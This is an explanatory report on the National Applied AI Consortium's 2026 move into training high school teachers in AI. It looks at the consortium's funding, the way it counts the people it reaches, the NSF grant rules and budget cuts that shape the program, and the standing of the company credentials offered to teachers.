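# The National Applied AI Consortium's expansion to high schools

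## The consortium and its work with community colleges

The National Applied AI Consortium (NAAIC) is a US network that trains teachers to teach artificial intelligence. Miami Dade College in Florida leads it, with Houston City College in Texas and Maricopa Community Colleges in Arizona as partners. In *NAAIC Expands AI Education Mission Into High Schools*, published in late May 2026, the consortium announced that it had a $299,990 grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and would train more than 600 high school teachers for free. The courses began that summer. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, listed six organizations supplying the courses, including the chipmaker Intel and the computing trade association CompTIA.

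NAAIC started in 2024 so that community colleges could help one another set up AI courses. It is now using much the same method with high schools. It gets training from companies and other outside groups, gives it to teachers for free, and relies on them to bring it into their classes. Its record with colleges is the closest thing to a trial of the high school program.

### Community colleges and the ATE program

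A community college is a public college that mainly offers two-year associate degrees and short certificates, usually at low tuition and close to where its students live. The United States has more than 900 of them, and they enroll about 40% of all undergraduates, according to *Strengthening Community Colleges for Advanced and Emerging Industries and the American Dream*, Jyotishi's (2026) testimony to a House subcommittee. Nearly 57% of their students come from households with incomes below twice the federal poverty level. The colleges also get much less public money per student than four-year institutions, and a college short of money has trouble hiring people who know a new field.

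Much of what community colleges teach is career and technical education (CTE), which prepares students for particular occupations. High schools teach CTE too, and through dual enrollment their students can take college courses for credit. In an extensive system like Iowa's, high school teachers are already preparing students for college programs. The Iowa Department of Education (2026) reports that in 2024–25 almost 7,000 students attended the 205 career academies run through the state's 30 regional centers, where they could choose from 49 community college degrees and diplomas.

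NSF's Advanced Technological Education (ATE) program funded NAAIC. In 1992, Congress called for a national program to train technicians at two-year colleges, and NSF set up ATE in response. Technicians here are people who install, run, test and repair technology that others have designed. ATE awards range from $70,000 to $7.5 million and can support secondary schools as well as colleges, according to EvaluATE, the program's evaluation hub at Western Michigan University. EvaluATE counted 312 lead investigators with active grants in its 2025 survey.

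ATE also pays for national centers, in which a college that has already built a good program helps others copy it. Antonio Delgado, a vice president at Miami Dade and now NAAIC's executive director, describes getting this kind of help in a 2026 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce*. When he set out a decade earlier to build a cybersecurity degree, he found that the fastest route was to learn from two ATE centers, one in Maryland and one in Washington State. They offered curricula, faculty training and mentors, and within three years Miami Dade had an associate degree in the subject. NAAIC applies the same idea to AI, with Miami Dade now helping other colleges.

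### The 2024 grant

All three colleges had started AI degrees early, and according to Delgado, other colleges were soon frequently asking them for site visits, course materials and advice. In August 2024 they won $2.8 million from ATE to form the consortium. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $2.8M to strengthen technical AI education at two-year institutions* describes the grant as a way to build a national community of practice (a standing group in which teachers share materials and experience). New America's *Community Colleges Unite to Scale AI Workforce Education* (2024) described a three-year plan, with activities to begin on October 1, 2024.

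Eduardo Salcedo, who teaches AI at Miami Dade, is the principal investigator, the person answerable to NSF for the project. The National Applied AI Consortium's *Consortium Overview* names Delgado, G. Raymond Brown of Houston and Habib Matar of Maricopa as co-investigators. In the grant abstract, ATE Central's *National Applied Artificial Intelligence Consortium*, the colleges set themselves three aims:

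- Recruit a national panel of employers, the Business & Industry Leadership Team (BILT), to say what knowledge and skills they will expect of graduates, and to keep that list current.
- Help two-year colleges develop technician-level AI courses, certificates and degrees. In practice this means mentors and a shared library of course materials.
- Train faculty to teach AI, through workshops with companies, regular meetings of the community of practice and a yearly summit.

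None of these mentions high schools, but the three colleges had been planning for them almost from the start, even though the May 2026 announcement presents them as a new step. In September 2024 the colleges won a separate $2 million from NSF, nearly seven times the budget of the 2026 expansion, for work beginning in January 2025. Miami Dade College's *AI Entry Pathways* describes how the money will fund a framework for preparing high school students for a two-year AI degree, an academy to train high school teachers, camps and dual enrollment courses, and some work with adult learners.

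### From company training to a student's timetable

NAAIC's method has several steps, and the consortium has less control over each one than over the one before.

Course design starts with employers. At Miami Dade, where Delgado's team developed this approach from 2020 on, employers on a panel told the college which jobs they were filling, what they expected entry-level hires to do, and what skills those jobs would need over the next 12 to 36 months. Faculty then built courses to match. "We don't need every hire to build new models from scratch," said Noelle Russell, a panel member who runs a company called the AI Leadership Institute. She wanted people who could work with data, test outputs and document decisions.

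The national panel includes experts from Intel, Microsoft, Honeywell Aerospace Technologies and Cloudflare, according to Penprase's *How Community Colleges Are Becoming America's AI Talent Engine*. This lineup is a little odd, because few community college graduates are likely to get AI jobs at the top technology companies, as Work Shift's *Making Sure AI Training Pays Off* reported in late 2024. Delgado told Work Shift that much of the demand he saw came from small businesses. Intel and Microsoft help to define the skills and supply some of the training, but they will probably hire rather few of the people who complete it. The courses may still be good, but this is a reason to want small employers on the panel too. New America reported that the consortium did intend to serve them.

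Next, companies hand over material. In ATE Impacts' *Building the Future of AI*, an interview from November 2024, Delgado listed what each one gives:

- Intel provides more than 1,000 hours of ready-made course content, with assignments, quizzes and lab exercises.
- Microsoft opens its curriculum for educators and runs bootcamps for faculty.
- Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has courses that lead toward its own certification exams.
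- Google makes its career certificates free to community colleges.

Faculty then take the training. One of the first courses was a Microsoft bootcamp in November 2024, which prepared 200 instructors to teach the skills for an entry-level certification in Microsoft's cloud AI services. The Virginia Community College System's *Free Training and Certification from the National Applied AI Consortium (NAAIC)* advertised a later course, Google's Generative AI Leader, which was scheduled for two afternoons in January, three and a half hours each. In this approach, which NAAIC calls "train the trainer," each instructor goes on to teach many students.

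The college then has to offer an AI program, and progress is slower at this stage. NAAIC assigns some colleges a mentor for one academic year. The mentor advises on which part of the college should house the program and how to set up a local employer panel, adapt the shared curriculum, and recruit working adults. In a testimonial on the consortium's website, Michelle Weghorst, a dean at Illinois Central College, credits NAAIC with helping her college market its program and form its own employer panel. NAAIC had mentored 16 colleges by mid-2026.

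Delgado acknowledges several obstacles. Many colleges have too few instructors who know any AI. Some get stuck on whether the subject belongs to computer science, business or engineering technology, and in many states a new degree takes longer to approve than the technology takes to change. Free training also does not give faculty the time to learn new material properly. *The Role of Community Colleges in Expanding Capacity in Undergraduate AI Education* (2026), a Computing Research Association workshop report, argues that they need stipends or a lighter teaching load to do this.

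Student enrollment is the last step, and NAAIC plays almost no part in it. An instructor who finishes a bootcamp counts as one trained instructor whether they launch a new AI course, add a week on AI to an accounting class, or go on teaching exactly as before.

In October 2025 the National Applied AI Consortium (NAAIC) announced a second large source of funding, $2 million from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The money was to expand the mentoring and pay for professional certifications and the February 2026 summit. The certifications were for K–12 teachers as well as college faculty, so Google was paying for part of the move into schools months before NAAIC announced the NSF grant for it.

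### Reach so far and the targets for 2027

The consortium and its leaders publish new totals every few months.

| Date | People trained | Institutions | Students | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | over 200 faculty | 100 colleges | not given | ATE Impacts |
| October 2025 | over 1,000 faculty | 320 colleges | over 31,000 | National Applied AI Consortium |
| May 2026 | 2,000 educators and staff | 440 institutions | over 50,000 | National Applied AI Consortium (website) |
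| Summer 2026 | over 3,000 faculty and staff | 550 colleges and universities | "tens of thousands" | Issues in Science and Technology |
| Target for 2027 | 10,000 faculty | not given | 1,000,000 | National Applied AI Consortium |

In June 2026 Puresource News, a news-summary site, put the number at approximately 3,200 faculty and staff, in an item about NSF's delay of that year's ATE awards. The number has grown, but the early totals are of faculty and the later ones include staff, some of whom presumably never teach a class. The 2024 figure also counts people who came to "training or convenings", so it may include some who only attended a meeting.

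The October 2025 release, which has the fullest set of numbers, reports more than 10,000 hours of training for about 1,000 faculty, or about 10 hours each. That is a little more than the two-afternoon Google course. It is enough to introduce an instructor to a subject, but a three-credit college course usually has about 45 hours of class time. In May 2026 the consortium's website still listed 10,000 hours, but the number of people had risen to 2,000. Either the hours were out of date or the average had fallen to about five.

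Reaching 10,000 faculty by the end of 2027 looks hard but possible. The total rose by roughly 2,200 between October 2025 and June 2026, or 275 a month. Going from 3,200 to 10,000 would take about 380 a month, or more if the target excludes staff.

The goal of a million students is much further off. The October 2025 figures give 31 students per faculty member, and the target requires 100. At the October ratio, 10,000 faculty would reach 310,000 students. The ratio could rise, since a full-time instructor with four or five classes may well teach 100 students in a term, and instructors trained in 2024 get new students every year. So far it has fallen, to 25 students per person trained in the May 2026 totals, perhaps because of the added staff.

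NAAIC also projected 250 new AI academic programs by 2027. The closest figure Delgado gives is the 16 mentored colleges. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a college can start a program without a mentor or start several with one mentor. Still, the gap is wide, and a new program is much better evidence of change than an attendance list.

### How NAAIC counts students

NAAIC's announcements describe students as "reached" or "impacted" and do not define either word. In the case study *NAAIC works with AWS Tech Alliance to build US-wide AI talent pipeline*, Amazon Web Services, a consortium partner, writes that it connected 134 faculty to training for its AI certification, helping them prepare 6,700 students for the exam. That is exactly 50 students per instructor. Real class lists are unlikely to average such a round number, so someone probably multiplied the number of instructors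 by an assumed number of students. The consortium's website also labels its figure of 50,000 students "estimated".

If NAAIC calculates its national student totals this way, they are only the faculty totals multiplied by a number of students per faculty member, and they add no information about what happens in classrooms. The multiplier has evidently changed, too. In the AWS case study, Delgado speaks of reaching 1 million students by training 50,000 faculty, or 20 students each. The October 2025 release has the same number of students but only 10,000 faculty, or 100 students each.

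No outside evaluation of NAAIC appears to have been published. The Computing Research Association's report comes closest to an endorsement, saying that the train-the-trainer model "has proven essential" to colleges starting AI programs. But Delgado is one of the report's seven authors, the report grew out of a workshop session with 10 participants, and its evidence on this point is the number of people reached, more than 2,000 faculty and over 50,000 students. Jyotishi praised the consortium to Congress on similar grounds, but he works at New America, where Delgado has been a fellow.

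NSF's regular monitoring would not settle the question. EvaluATE surveys every ATE project each year, but it relies on answers from the people running the projects. *ATE annual survey* (McClure, Sturgis and Becho, 2024) cautions that the program's student totals may count the same student more than once. Delgado writes that the "next step" for NAAIC is to measure outcomes such as completed credentials, job placement and wage gains as well as participation. When the consortium took on high schools, it could say roughly how many college instructors it had trained, but it had not yet shown what their students gained from the training.

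## The high school grant and the federal policy behind it

The high school grant is NSF award 2619119, and it gives Miami Dade $299,990, with Delgado as principal investigator. In the project abstract, NSF's *EAGER: National AI Entry Pathways*, the colleges argue that most high school teachers are unprepared to teach AI because good training is hard to find and they face "an overwhelming flood of disconnected materials." Their answer is a national hub with three parts:

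- A year-long National AI Teacher Academy for at least 600 credentialed teachers of CTE and computer science. The teachers work toward AI credentials that industry recognizes, and get help bringing new AI content into their classes.
- A free online repository of ready-to-use teaching materials. The project will write some of these and collect others.
- A national community of practice, with regular meetings and a monthly newsletter.

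NAAIC announced the grant on May 26, 2026. On June 15, Kelly's *NAAIC Expands AI Workforce Development Efforts to High Schools* restated the announcement in the education technology magazine THE Journal without adding to it.

The announcement is less specific than the abstract. In the announcement, the National Applied AI Consortium offered "free professional development opportunities" to more than 600 high school teachers, but did not mention the academy, its year-long duration or the restriction to CTE and computer science. It did mention "self-guided certifications" and summer training from partners. A teacher who finishes one short online course in July would seem to count toward the 600 in the announcement, but that course could hardly be called a year-long academy. The academy may turn out to be a selection of partners' courses spread over a year.

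The figure of 600 teachers is also the only numerical target in either document. The colleges don't say how many teachers should earn a credential, how many should teach something new afterwards, or how large the repository should be. Amy Rubinson, NAAIC's K-12 AI director, spoke of "motivating thousands of students", a modest number by the consortium's standards. At the 31 students per instructor in its October 2025 figures, 600 teachers would reach 18,600 students.

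OpenGrants, a grant-search site that reproduces the NSF record, lists January 31, 2028 as the award's "deadline." This is almost certainly the date the award ends, since NSF has already made the grant. Courses start in summer 2026, so the colleges have time for one full academy year and about half of another.

### An EAGER grant

NSF gives small EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research (EAGER) to support ideas at an early stage. The idea should be "untested, but potentially transformative," according to *EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research (EAGER) at NSF*, a guide from Texas A&M International University. The program officer, the NSF employee who manages grants in that field, decides after an internal review, without outside experts. Applicants must put EAGER in the proposal's title and supply an email from NSF, as a Georgia Tech reference sheet explains, so they need somebody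 at the agency to be interested before they apply.

For years the most an EAGER could pay was $300,000 over two years, and the NAAIC grant is $10 below that. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the limit to $400,000 for awards made from December 8, 2025. The colleges probably drew up their budget under the old limit. A total so close to that limit also suggests that they planned the work to fit the maximum rather than starting from the cost of training 600 teachers.

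The project is a slightly awkward fit for a grant meant for untested ideas, because the colleges say in the abstract that they are "building on a proven teacher-training model." They have shown that the model attracts many college instructors, but not what students gain from it. Taking it to high schools is new, so there is a reasonable case for exploratory funding. But one would then expect the colleges to test it there, for example by running the academy with a first group of teachers, checking what changed in their classrooms and publishing the results. The abstract includes no such step. The full proposal may have an evaluation plan, since NSF expects every proposal to include some way of assessing success.

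Speed may better explain the choice. The University of Northern Colorado's research office told faculty in its *Friday June 20 2025 Funding Opportunities and Announcements Newsletter* (2025) that EAGERs could be especially attractive at that time, because NSF had to commit its money by September and could approve them without external review. NSF was behind on its grants again in 2026.

An EAGER also differs less from an ordinary NSF grant than it used to. In the December 2025 notice, NSF set a minimum of two reviewers for most full proposals and allowed its own staff to do reviews. These rules may change again soon. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the agency proposed replacing its whole grant guide in July 2026.

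### What $500 per teacher can pay for

Divided among 600 teachers, the grant comes to $499.98 each. Less than that is available for training, because the grant also has to cover the repository, the meetings, the newsletter and the people who run them. An EAGER budget must also include indirect costs, which are the college's charge for buildings, accounting and administration.

If Miami Dade employed one coordinator for two years, at $80,000 a year with benefits, about $140,000 would be left, or $233 per teacher. The remaining money would not be enough to write a year-long course, hire instructors to teach it and buy 600 exam places, let alone pay the teachers for their time.

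The plan can still work because the courses are already online, and adding another 600 people costs the companies and nonprofits that run them very little. So the partners have to supply the course content, the websites that deliver it, most of the instructors and free or discounted exams, while NAAIC recruits teachers, organizes them into groups and keeps them in touch. Part of the Google.org money is for K–12 teachers' certifications, which should help with the exams.

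This limits NAAIC's control over what the academy teaches, because it mostly has to choose from what its partners already offer. It also means teachers will probably have to give up evenings or summers, so the Computing Research Association's case for stipends or lighter teaching loads seems to apply to them as much as to college faculty.

Six hundred teachers is a small number for a national program, an average of 12 per state. The $300,000 would be a very good price if each of them used the training for years and shared it with colleagues, but it would achieve little if most of them finished a course and didn't change their teaching.

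### The executive order and NSF's letters

In the abstract, the colleges tie the project to a federal push that began with Executive Order 14277, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order created a task force to set up public-private partnerships that would provide AI resources for K-12 schools. It directed the Secretary of Education to prioritize AI in discretionary grants for teacher training, and the director of NSF to prioritize research on the use of AI in education. NAAIC's high school program is close to the kind of partnership the order called for, with companies giving away courses and a federal agency paying a public college to organize them.

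NSF responded to the order with two Dear Colleague Letters, which covered teacher training and high school programs, and a call for research proposals. A third letter offered small sums to help school teams enter the Presidential AI Challenge, a national competition that the order set up. In all three letters, NSF invited requests for supplements, which add money to a grant the applicant already holds, so newcomers could not apply.

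The broadest letter, NSF's *Expanding K-12 Resources For AI Education*, was open to grant holders in seven of the agency's directorates (its main divisions). NSF gave priority to activities that could be in classrooms within 12 months and wanted materials that teachers could use "out of the box," without support from outside staff. *ExLENT and ATE Supplement Opportunity* was for holders of grants from ATE or ExLENT, a program for hands-on learning in new technologies. Projects had to include community colleges, high schools and industry partners. The competition letter was *Supplemental Funding Requests to Support K-12 Artificial Intelligence Teams*. An event notice for it, *Dear Colleague Letter* (2025), gives the cap and the deadline.

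| Letter | Who could ask | Most they could get | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-12 resources | Grant holders with K-12 AI or computer science experience | 20% of the original award, up to $300,000 | December 1, 2025 (later requests only if NSF kept the offer open) |
| ExLENT and ATE | Holders of ExLENT and ATE grants | 20% of the original award | December 15, 2025 |
| Presidential AI Challenge | Holders of STEM Education grants | $25,000 | November 7, 2025 |

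In the abstract, the colleges write that their project contributes to the goals of "Dear Colleague Letter NSF 25-035." NSF's web versions of the K-12 resources letter and the ExLENT and ATE letter don't show their numbers, so it is uncertain which letter this is. The K-12 resources letter is the most likely match. It had four themes: teacher professional development, curricula, technology and tools, and networks. The academy, the repository and the community of practice fit three of these well. Both the letter and the abstract also use the phrase "new AI course content." The ExLENT and ATE letter was mainly about student activities such as dual enrollment and workplace learning, and the new grant pays for neither.

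Whichever letter it was, award 2619119 is not a supplement. It has its own number, title and abstract, and the colleges claim only to share the letter's goals. It is a little puzzling that they took this route, because they had won two NSF grants that might have qualified for a supplement:

- The 2024 ATE grant was worth $2.8 million. Under the ExLENT and ATE letter, 20% of that is $560,000, nearly twice what they got. They would have had to bring in high schools as partners and propose activities for students.
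- The $2 million AI Entry Pathways grant already included a high school teacher academy. Twenty percent is $400,000, so the K-12 resources letter would have capped the supplement at $300,000, almost exactly the size of the new award.

Perhaps they missed the deadlines, or a program officer suggested an EAGER. Or perhaps the $2 million grant was no longer active, so there was nothing to supplement.

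### The earlier $2 million award

NSF made that grant, award 2433939, in September 2024 under its EducateAI initiative. RIT's *NSF Launches EducateAI Initiative* lists improving AI teaching in high schools among the initiative's aims. NSF's computer science and STEM Education directorates funded the grant. Delgado led this project too, with Habib Matar and Nickolas Dodd of Maricopa and Samir Saber of Houston. Miami Dade College lists four objectives for the project, one of which carries over to the new grant.

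| Objective of the 2024 award | In the 2026 grant |
|---|---|
| A framework for preparing high school students for a two-year AI degree | Absent |
| An AI Teacher Academy for high school teachers | Kept, with a target of at least 600 teachers |
| Camps and dual enrollment courses for high school students | Absent |
| Strategies to help adult learners join two-year AI programs | Absent |

The new grant adds the repository, the newsletter and the community of practice, but it drops every activity in which the colleges would have worked directly with students. This is a loss because dual enrollment gives students college credit and leaves the college with a record it can later use to check whether they enrolled in a degree. Students whose teachers attended an academy may learn just as much, but the college has no record of them.

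Choosing online teacher training over dual enrollment makes sense given the budget. Dual enrollment depends on agreements between particular colleges and school districts, and $300,000 would not be enough to arrange many of these around the country. Online training can be offered nationally from the start. However, the project is titled "National AI Entry Pathways," and it now leaves most of the pathway into college to others.

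Neither NSF nor the colleges appear to have said publicly whether the 2024 award continued, ended early or was one of the many that NSF terminated in 2025. Miami Dade's page about the award still says the project "is set to start in January 2025" and reports no results. The circumstantial evidence is mixed.

There are three reasons to suspect that the old project stopped. In its May 2026 announcement, NAAIC said that "until now" it had focused on community colleges, which would be strange if it had been running a high school teacher academy for 16 months. The new grant also reuses the old project's name and central activity. And the old project aimed at a "diverse, well-trained AI workforce," wording that became risky in 2025, when NSF began requiring grant recipients to certify that they ran no programs promoting what it called "discriminatory equity ideology."

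AI education was one of the few subjects the administration wanted more of. NSF probably did not object to the earlier project, since it gave the same investigator a new award under nearly the same title. The "proven teacher-training model" in the new abstract could be the earlier academy.

Official lists of terminated grants are not fully reliable either. Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks terminations, found that NSF's list of May 22, 2025, included more than 90 grants that had already ended when the agency terminated them.

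If the earlier award is still running, the academy has a second source of money and $500 per teacher is an underestimate. If NSF cancelled it early on, the 2026 grant for expanding into high schools only restores about 15% of the money for a plan the colleges already had in 2024.

### Cuts and delays at NSF

NSF was cancelling grants in the same weeks that the White House was asking it to do more for AI education. NSF announced new priorities on April 18, 2025, and its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned on April 24, the day after Trump signed the executive order. By late May, NSF had terminated more than 1,700 grants, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). The STEM Education directorate, which runs ATE, accounted for 800 of them.

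NSF said that the cuts and the reorganization would produce a stronger STEM workforce. It told researchers that a new structure and simpler reviews would reduce administrative burdens inside and outside the agency, and that it would keep investing in AI, quantum information science and biotechnology. Experts quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Scientific Community Fears for Future of STEM Workforce Amid NSF Overhaul* (2025) expected the opposite effect, because so many of the cuts fell on education. Erik Jacobsen, a professor of mathematics education at Indiana University, was close to finishing a multiyear project on teacher bias when NSF ended his grant for not matching its priorities.

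AI education did comparatively well as funding for K-12 STEM education research shrank. In August 2025, NSF issued a new call for research on K-12 STEM teaching, with $30 million available and AI as the main subject. Education Week (2025) reported that this was about half the previous funding, and that the largest possible grant had fallen from $5 million to $750,000. NAAIC's high school funding also fell, from a $2 million award in 2024 to a $300,000 award in 2026. Its focus on AI probably helped it get a grant at all.

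For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half, but Congress cut it by 3.4%, to $8.8 billion. STEM Education lost about a fifth of its funding, falling from nearly $1.2 billion to $938 million, but ATE kept its usual $75 million. These figures are from a May 2026 *Washington Watch* column in CC Daily by Jim Hermes, who lobbies for the American Association of Community Colleges.

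For 2027, the administration proposed cutting NSF's budget by 55%, to just under $4 billion. The proposal would also end separate funding for STEM Education and move some of that work into NSF's main research account. It does not mention ATE. A House subcommittee approved a smaller cut of $1.75 billion, or 20%, but it too left out money for STEM Education.

Hermes did not expect the threat to ATE to succeed, because the final law is usually closer to the Senate's version, and the Senate had not cut ATE the previous year. He was asking Congress for $10 million more. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, took a similar view of Congress in September. He found that NSF's standing in the executive branch had "collapsed" while the appropriations committees kept defending it, and he looked to those committees to act in December.

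The 2024 grant that created NAAIC came through ATE, which depends on the STEM Education money that the administration wants to end. NSF paid for the high school grant from its research account, which would survive under these plans, though much reduced. The high school work's funding is therefore safer, but the work still depends on the consortium that ATE funds.

NSF still has to award the money Congress provides. *Community Colleges Advocate for NSF Program Amid Upheaval at Agency* (Weissman, 2026) reported in June that the colleges worried rapid changes at NSF would hamper the program. Puresource News, summarizing that article, wrote that ATE had delayed its 2026 awards and had lost half its staff since Trump's second term began. NSF had also put senior appointees in charge of grant decisions. In April, Trump had fired the entire National Science Board, which oversees the agency and approves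 its largest awards.

The colleges' main objection is that ATE produces the workers the administration says it wants. Salcedo, who leads the 2024 NAAIC grant, did not think the consortium could have existed without the program, Puresource News reported. Los Angeles Pierce College used ATE money to start a biotechnology program in 2022, and enrollment in the associate degree grew from about 20 students a year to more than 80. Ellen Hause of the community college association said that hampering ATE would make it harder for colleges to respond to industry needs.

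NSF's grantmaking has slowed, which weakens its efficiency argument. By mid-September 2026, with two weeks of the fiscal year left, it had made 6,200 awards, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) puts the money awarded at $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion. An NSF spokesperson replied to Quinn's questions but gave no explanation. NSF does not have to return what it left unspent, so it may award some of the money later.

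The reorganization also affects one of the directorates behind the K-12 resources letter. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* that NSF plans to close the unit in fiscal 2027 and that researchers and faculty have sued to stop it.

NAAIC will need new money fairly soon. The consortium planned its ATE work to run from October 2024 to autumn 2027, and the high school grant appears to end four months later. The colleges have promised "continued growth beyond the project period." Teachers could keep using the repository for a while without much help, and the partners' courses don't depend on NSF. But someone has to run the meetings and the newsletter, and the materials will need regular updates because AI changes quickly.

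## Company credentials for teachers: CompTIA and Knowledge Pillars

NAAIC's first course for high school teachers began before the consortium announced its NSF grant. On February 4, 2026, CompTIA's *Free AI training and credentials available to high school teachers* (2026) invited applications for 100 places. The course ran from April 7 to May 29, ending three days after NAAIC announced the expansion. A second CompTIA cohort and an academy run by Knowledge Pillars, a testing company in Utah, followed in the summer. In all three programs, teachers work mostly on their own through a company's online material and then take the company's test.

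### CompTIA's two cohorts

Teachers in the spring cohort took two introductory courses, which CompTIA describes as follows:

- AI Essentials covers generative AI (software that produces text, images or code), chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, responsible use of data, and practical uses.
- AI Prompting Essentials gives more practice in writing prompts, the instructions a person types into a chatbot. It also covers automation and responsible use.

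Neither credential is specifically for teachers. The teacher-specific material came from guided sessions and a CompTIA-certified instructor. According to NAAIC, the sessions included labs, ways of explaining AI to high school students, and advice on using AI for lesson planning, grading and paperwork. This advice may save teachers time, but it does not add AI to the curriculum.

The second cohort, from July 7 to September 7, got a much longer course, AI Fundamentals. CompTIA put it on sale in June 2026 as a three-credit college course for first-year and non-technical students, at $99 per learner. It has 50 to 56 hours of instruction and requires no programming. Students learn to:

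- explain how chatbots and other modern AI work in broad terms
- decide when AI suits a task and when it does not
- recognize bias, privacy risks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact)
- write prompts and improve the results with follow-up questions
- check AI output for errors
- use AI for writing, study and simple analysis
- identify tasks that AI could partly automate
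- discuss their AI skills with employers and plan what to learn next

This course is better for teachers than the two spring courses. One of those was devoted to prompting, which is only one of eight aims here, and checking output is a separate aim. At fifty hours, the course is also about five times as long as the average training that NAAIC reported for college faculty in October 2025. But finishing it in nine weeks takes nearly six hours a week, and many schools reopen in August.

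Students practice in CompTIA's own simulated environment, where software grades many of the exercises. A school therefore doesn't need accounts with ChatGPT or Copilot, which avoids some privacy problems. But students get less experience with real chatbots, which can fail in ways the exercises don't cover.

### What a CompCert shows

Teachers who pass the test at the end of a CompTIA course earn a CompCert, short for Competency Certificate. For the Essentials courses, this test has 25 multiple-choice questions based on short scenarios, according to CompTIA's *What is the Difference Between COMPCERT and CERTIFICATION*. The certifications CompTIA sells, such as A+ for IT support and Security+ for cybersecurity, are a different kind of credential, with longer exams that often include practical tasks.

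Carl Bowman, CompTIA's senior vice president of exam services, explained the difference between the two credentials in Certification Magazine's *Certifications vs. certificates* (2023). For a certification, the question is "Can you do the job?", while for a certificate it is "Did you learn what you expected to learn?" Bowman does not use the name CompCert, but his account very probably applies to CompCerts. He was announcing that CompTIA would turn the "Pro" exams of TestOut, a company it had just bought, into certificates, and CompTIA now awards CompCerts for a range of Pro courses.

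| | Certificate | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The content of a course | An analysis of a particular job |
| Identity check | Not required | Required |
| Proctor (someone who supervises the exam) | Not normally required | Required, from an outside company |
| Pass mark | Set by comparison with other test takers | Set against a fixed standard |
| Evidence of job readiness | No | Yes, for the job in question |

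The weaker test is mostly fine for teachers, who have little reason to cheat on a free course and can get a rough idea from 25 questions of whether they understood it. The CompCert is less convincing when schools or employers rely on it. When CompTIA launched AI Fundamentals, it told institutions that the credential provides "independent confirmation" of workforce-ready skills. CompTIA presumably meant independent of the school, since it wrote and sells both the course and the test.

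### Knowledge Pillars and Intel

Knowledge Pillars is much newer than CompTIA. It began in 2020, according to a promotional page by its chief academic officer, *Technology-driven Skills Validation for Future Careers* (Whatley, 2021). Its AI Certifications Teacher Academy ran from July 21 to August 23, 2026, and offered teachers three credentials: AI Industry Acceleration Specialist, Coding in AI Specialist, and AI Business Implementation Practitioner.

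Knowledge Pillars (2026) announced the academy for teachers of AI, computer science, robotics, business and CTE. They get a welcome session with a facilitator, help preparing for the exams, material to study at their own pace, and support with using it in class. The company lists the topics for all three credentials together:

- AI fundamentals and responsible use
- putting AI into business workflows, and practical deployment
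- AI development in the programming language Python
- the concepts behind training a model
- applied problem solving

The Python and model-training topics presumably belong to the coding credential, and workflows and deployment to the business one. The title "AI Industry Acceleration Specialist" doesn't make clear what its holder can do. No detailed exam objectives, listing the skills each test covers and how much each counts, have turned up for any of the three. Teachers and schools would want to see these before planning a course around the exams.

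The company's exams in other subjects look more demanding than a CompCert test. Candidates carry out tasks in working software instead of choosing from a list of answers, according to WordCamp Asia's company profile, *Knowledge Pillars Education Inc*. An undated review page, OpenEd's *Knowledge Pillars*, describes proctored online exams in a live coding environment, at roughly $50 to $75 each. No price was found for the three AI exams, but at those rates all three would cost $150 to $225 per student, or $4,500 to $6,750 for a class of 30.

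No completion or pass figures were found for either company's teacher programs. All three cohorts had ended by early September, so NAAIC presumably knows how many teachers finished. OpenEd reports that 70% of students in one program passed the Knowledge Pillars Python exam on their first attempt, and a Florida middle school teacher quoted on the same page reported that all students passed. These figures are weak evidence of how teachers would do on a different exam. The missing figures matter because people easily drop out of free, self-paced courses.

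MeriTalk SLG names Intel among the six training providers but gives a schedule or description only for the other five. The simplest guess is that Intel will give high school teachers some of the course content it already gives NAAIC's colleges. If so, teachers would get something closer to a library of materials than a course, and they would need help choosing from it.

### Are they "industry-recognized"?

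According to the NSF abstract, teachers will receive credentials that industry recognizes. Aaron Osmond, chief executive of Knowledge Pillars, calls his company's credentials "industry recognized", and another NAAIC partner promises "industry-recognized certifications" in aiEDU's *AI Readiness Report* (2026). The phrase has no fixed meaning. It could mean that employers ask for the credential in job advertisements, that they know what it is, or only that a company in the industry issues it.

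CompTIA uses the phrase more carefully. On its help page, it describes a certification as "a professional, industry-recognized credential" and a CompCert as ideal for "personal development or internal recognition." By the company's own definitions, the CompCerts that teachers earn are not industry-recognized credentials. On another help page, though, CompTIA calls CompCerts proof of competency for employers and clients. Much of a CompCert's appeal still comes from CompTIA's reputation, which the company's certifications earned under stricter rules.

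Knowledge Pillars' exams may well be harder to pass than CompTIA's, but few people have heard of them. One homeschooling parent quoted by OpenEd had to explain to their co-op what the certification was.

State lists offer a rough outside check. Ohio gives each approved high school credential a number of points based on employer demand and its role in hiring, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Industry-Recognized Credential Seal*. A student needs 12 points in one career field to earn the seal. These values come from the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Information Technology*, the list for that field as it stood in March 2026:

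| Credential | Points |
|---|---|
| Ohio driver's license | 1 |
| Certiport Information Technology Specialist: Artificial Intelligence | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure AI Fundamentals | 4 |
| CompTIA A+ | 6 |
| Cisco Certified Network Associate | 12 |
| The six AI credentials offered to NAAIC teachers | not on the list |

Certiport is a testing business owned by the education company Pearson. Its AI exam, which is probably the closest to the ones the teachers took, was worth as much as a driver's license. The Microsoft certification was worth more, and it appears to be the one that NAAIC's November 2024 bootcamp prepared college instructors to teach. The high school teachers have so far been offered a credential with less standing.

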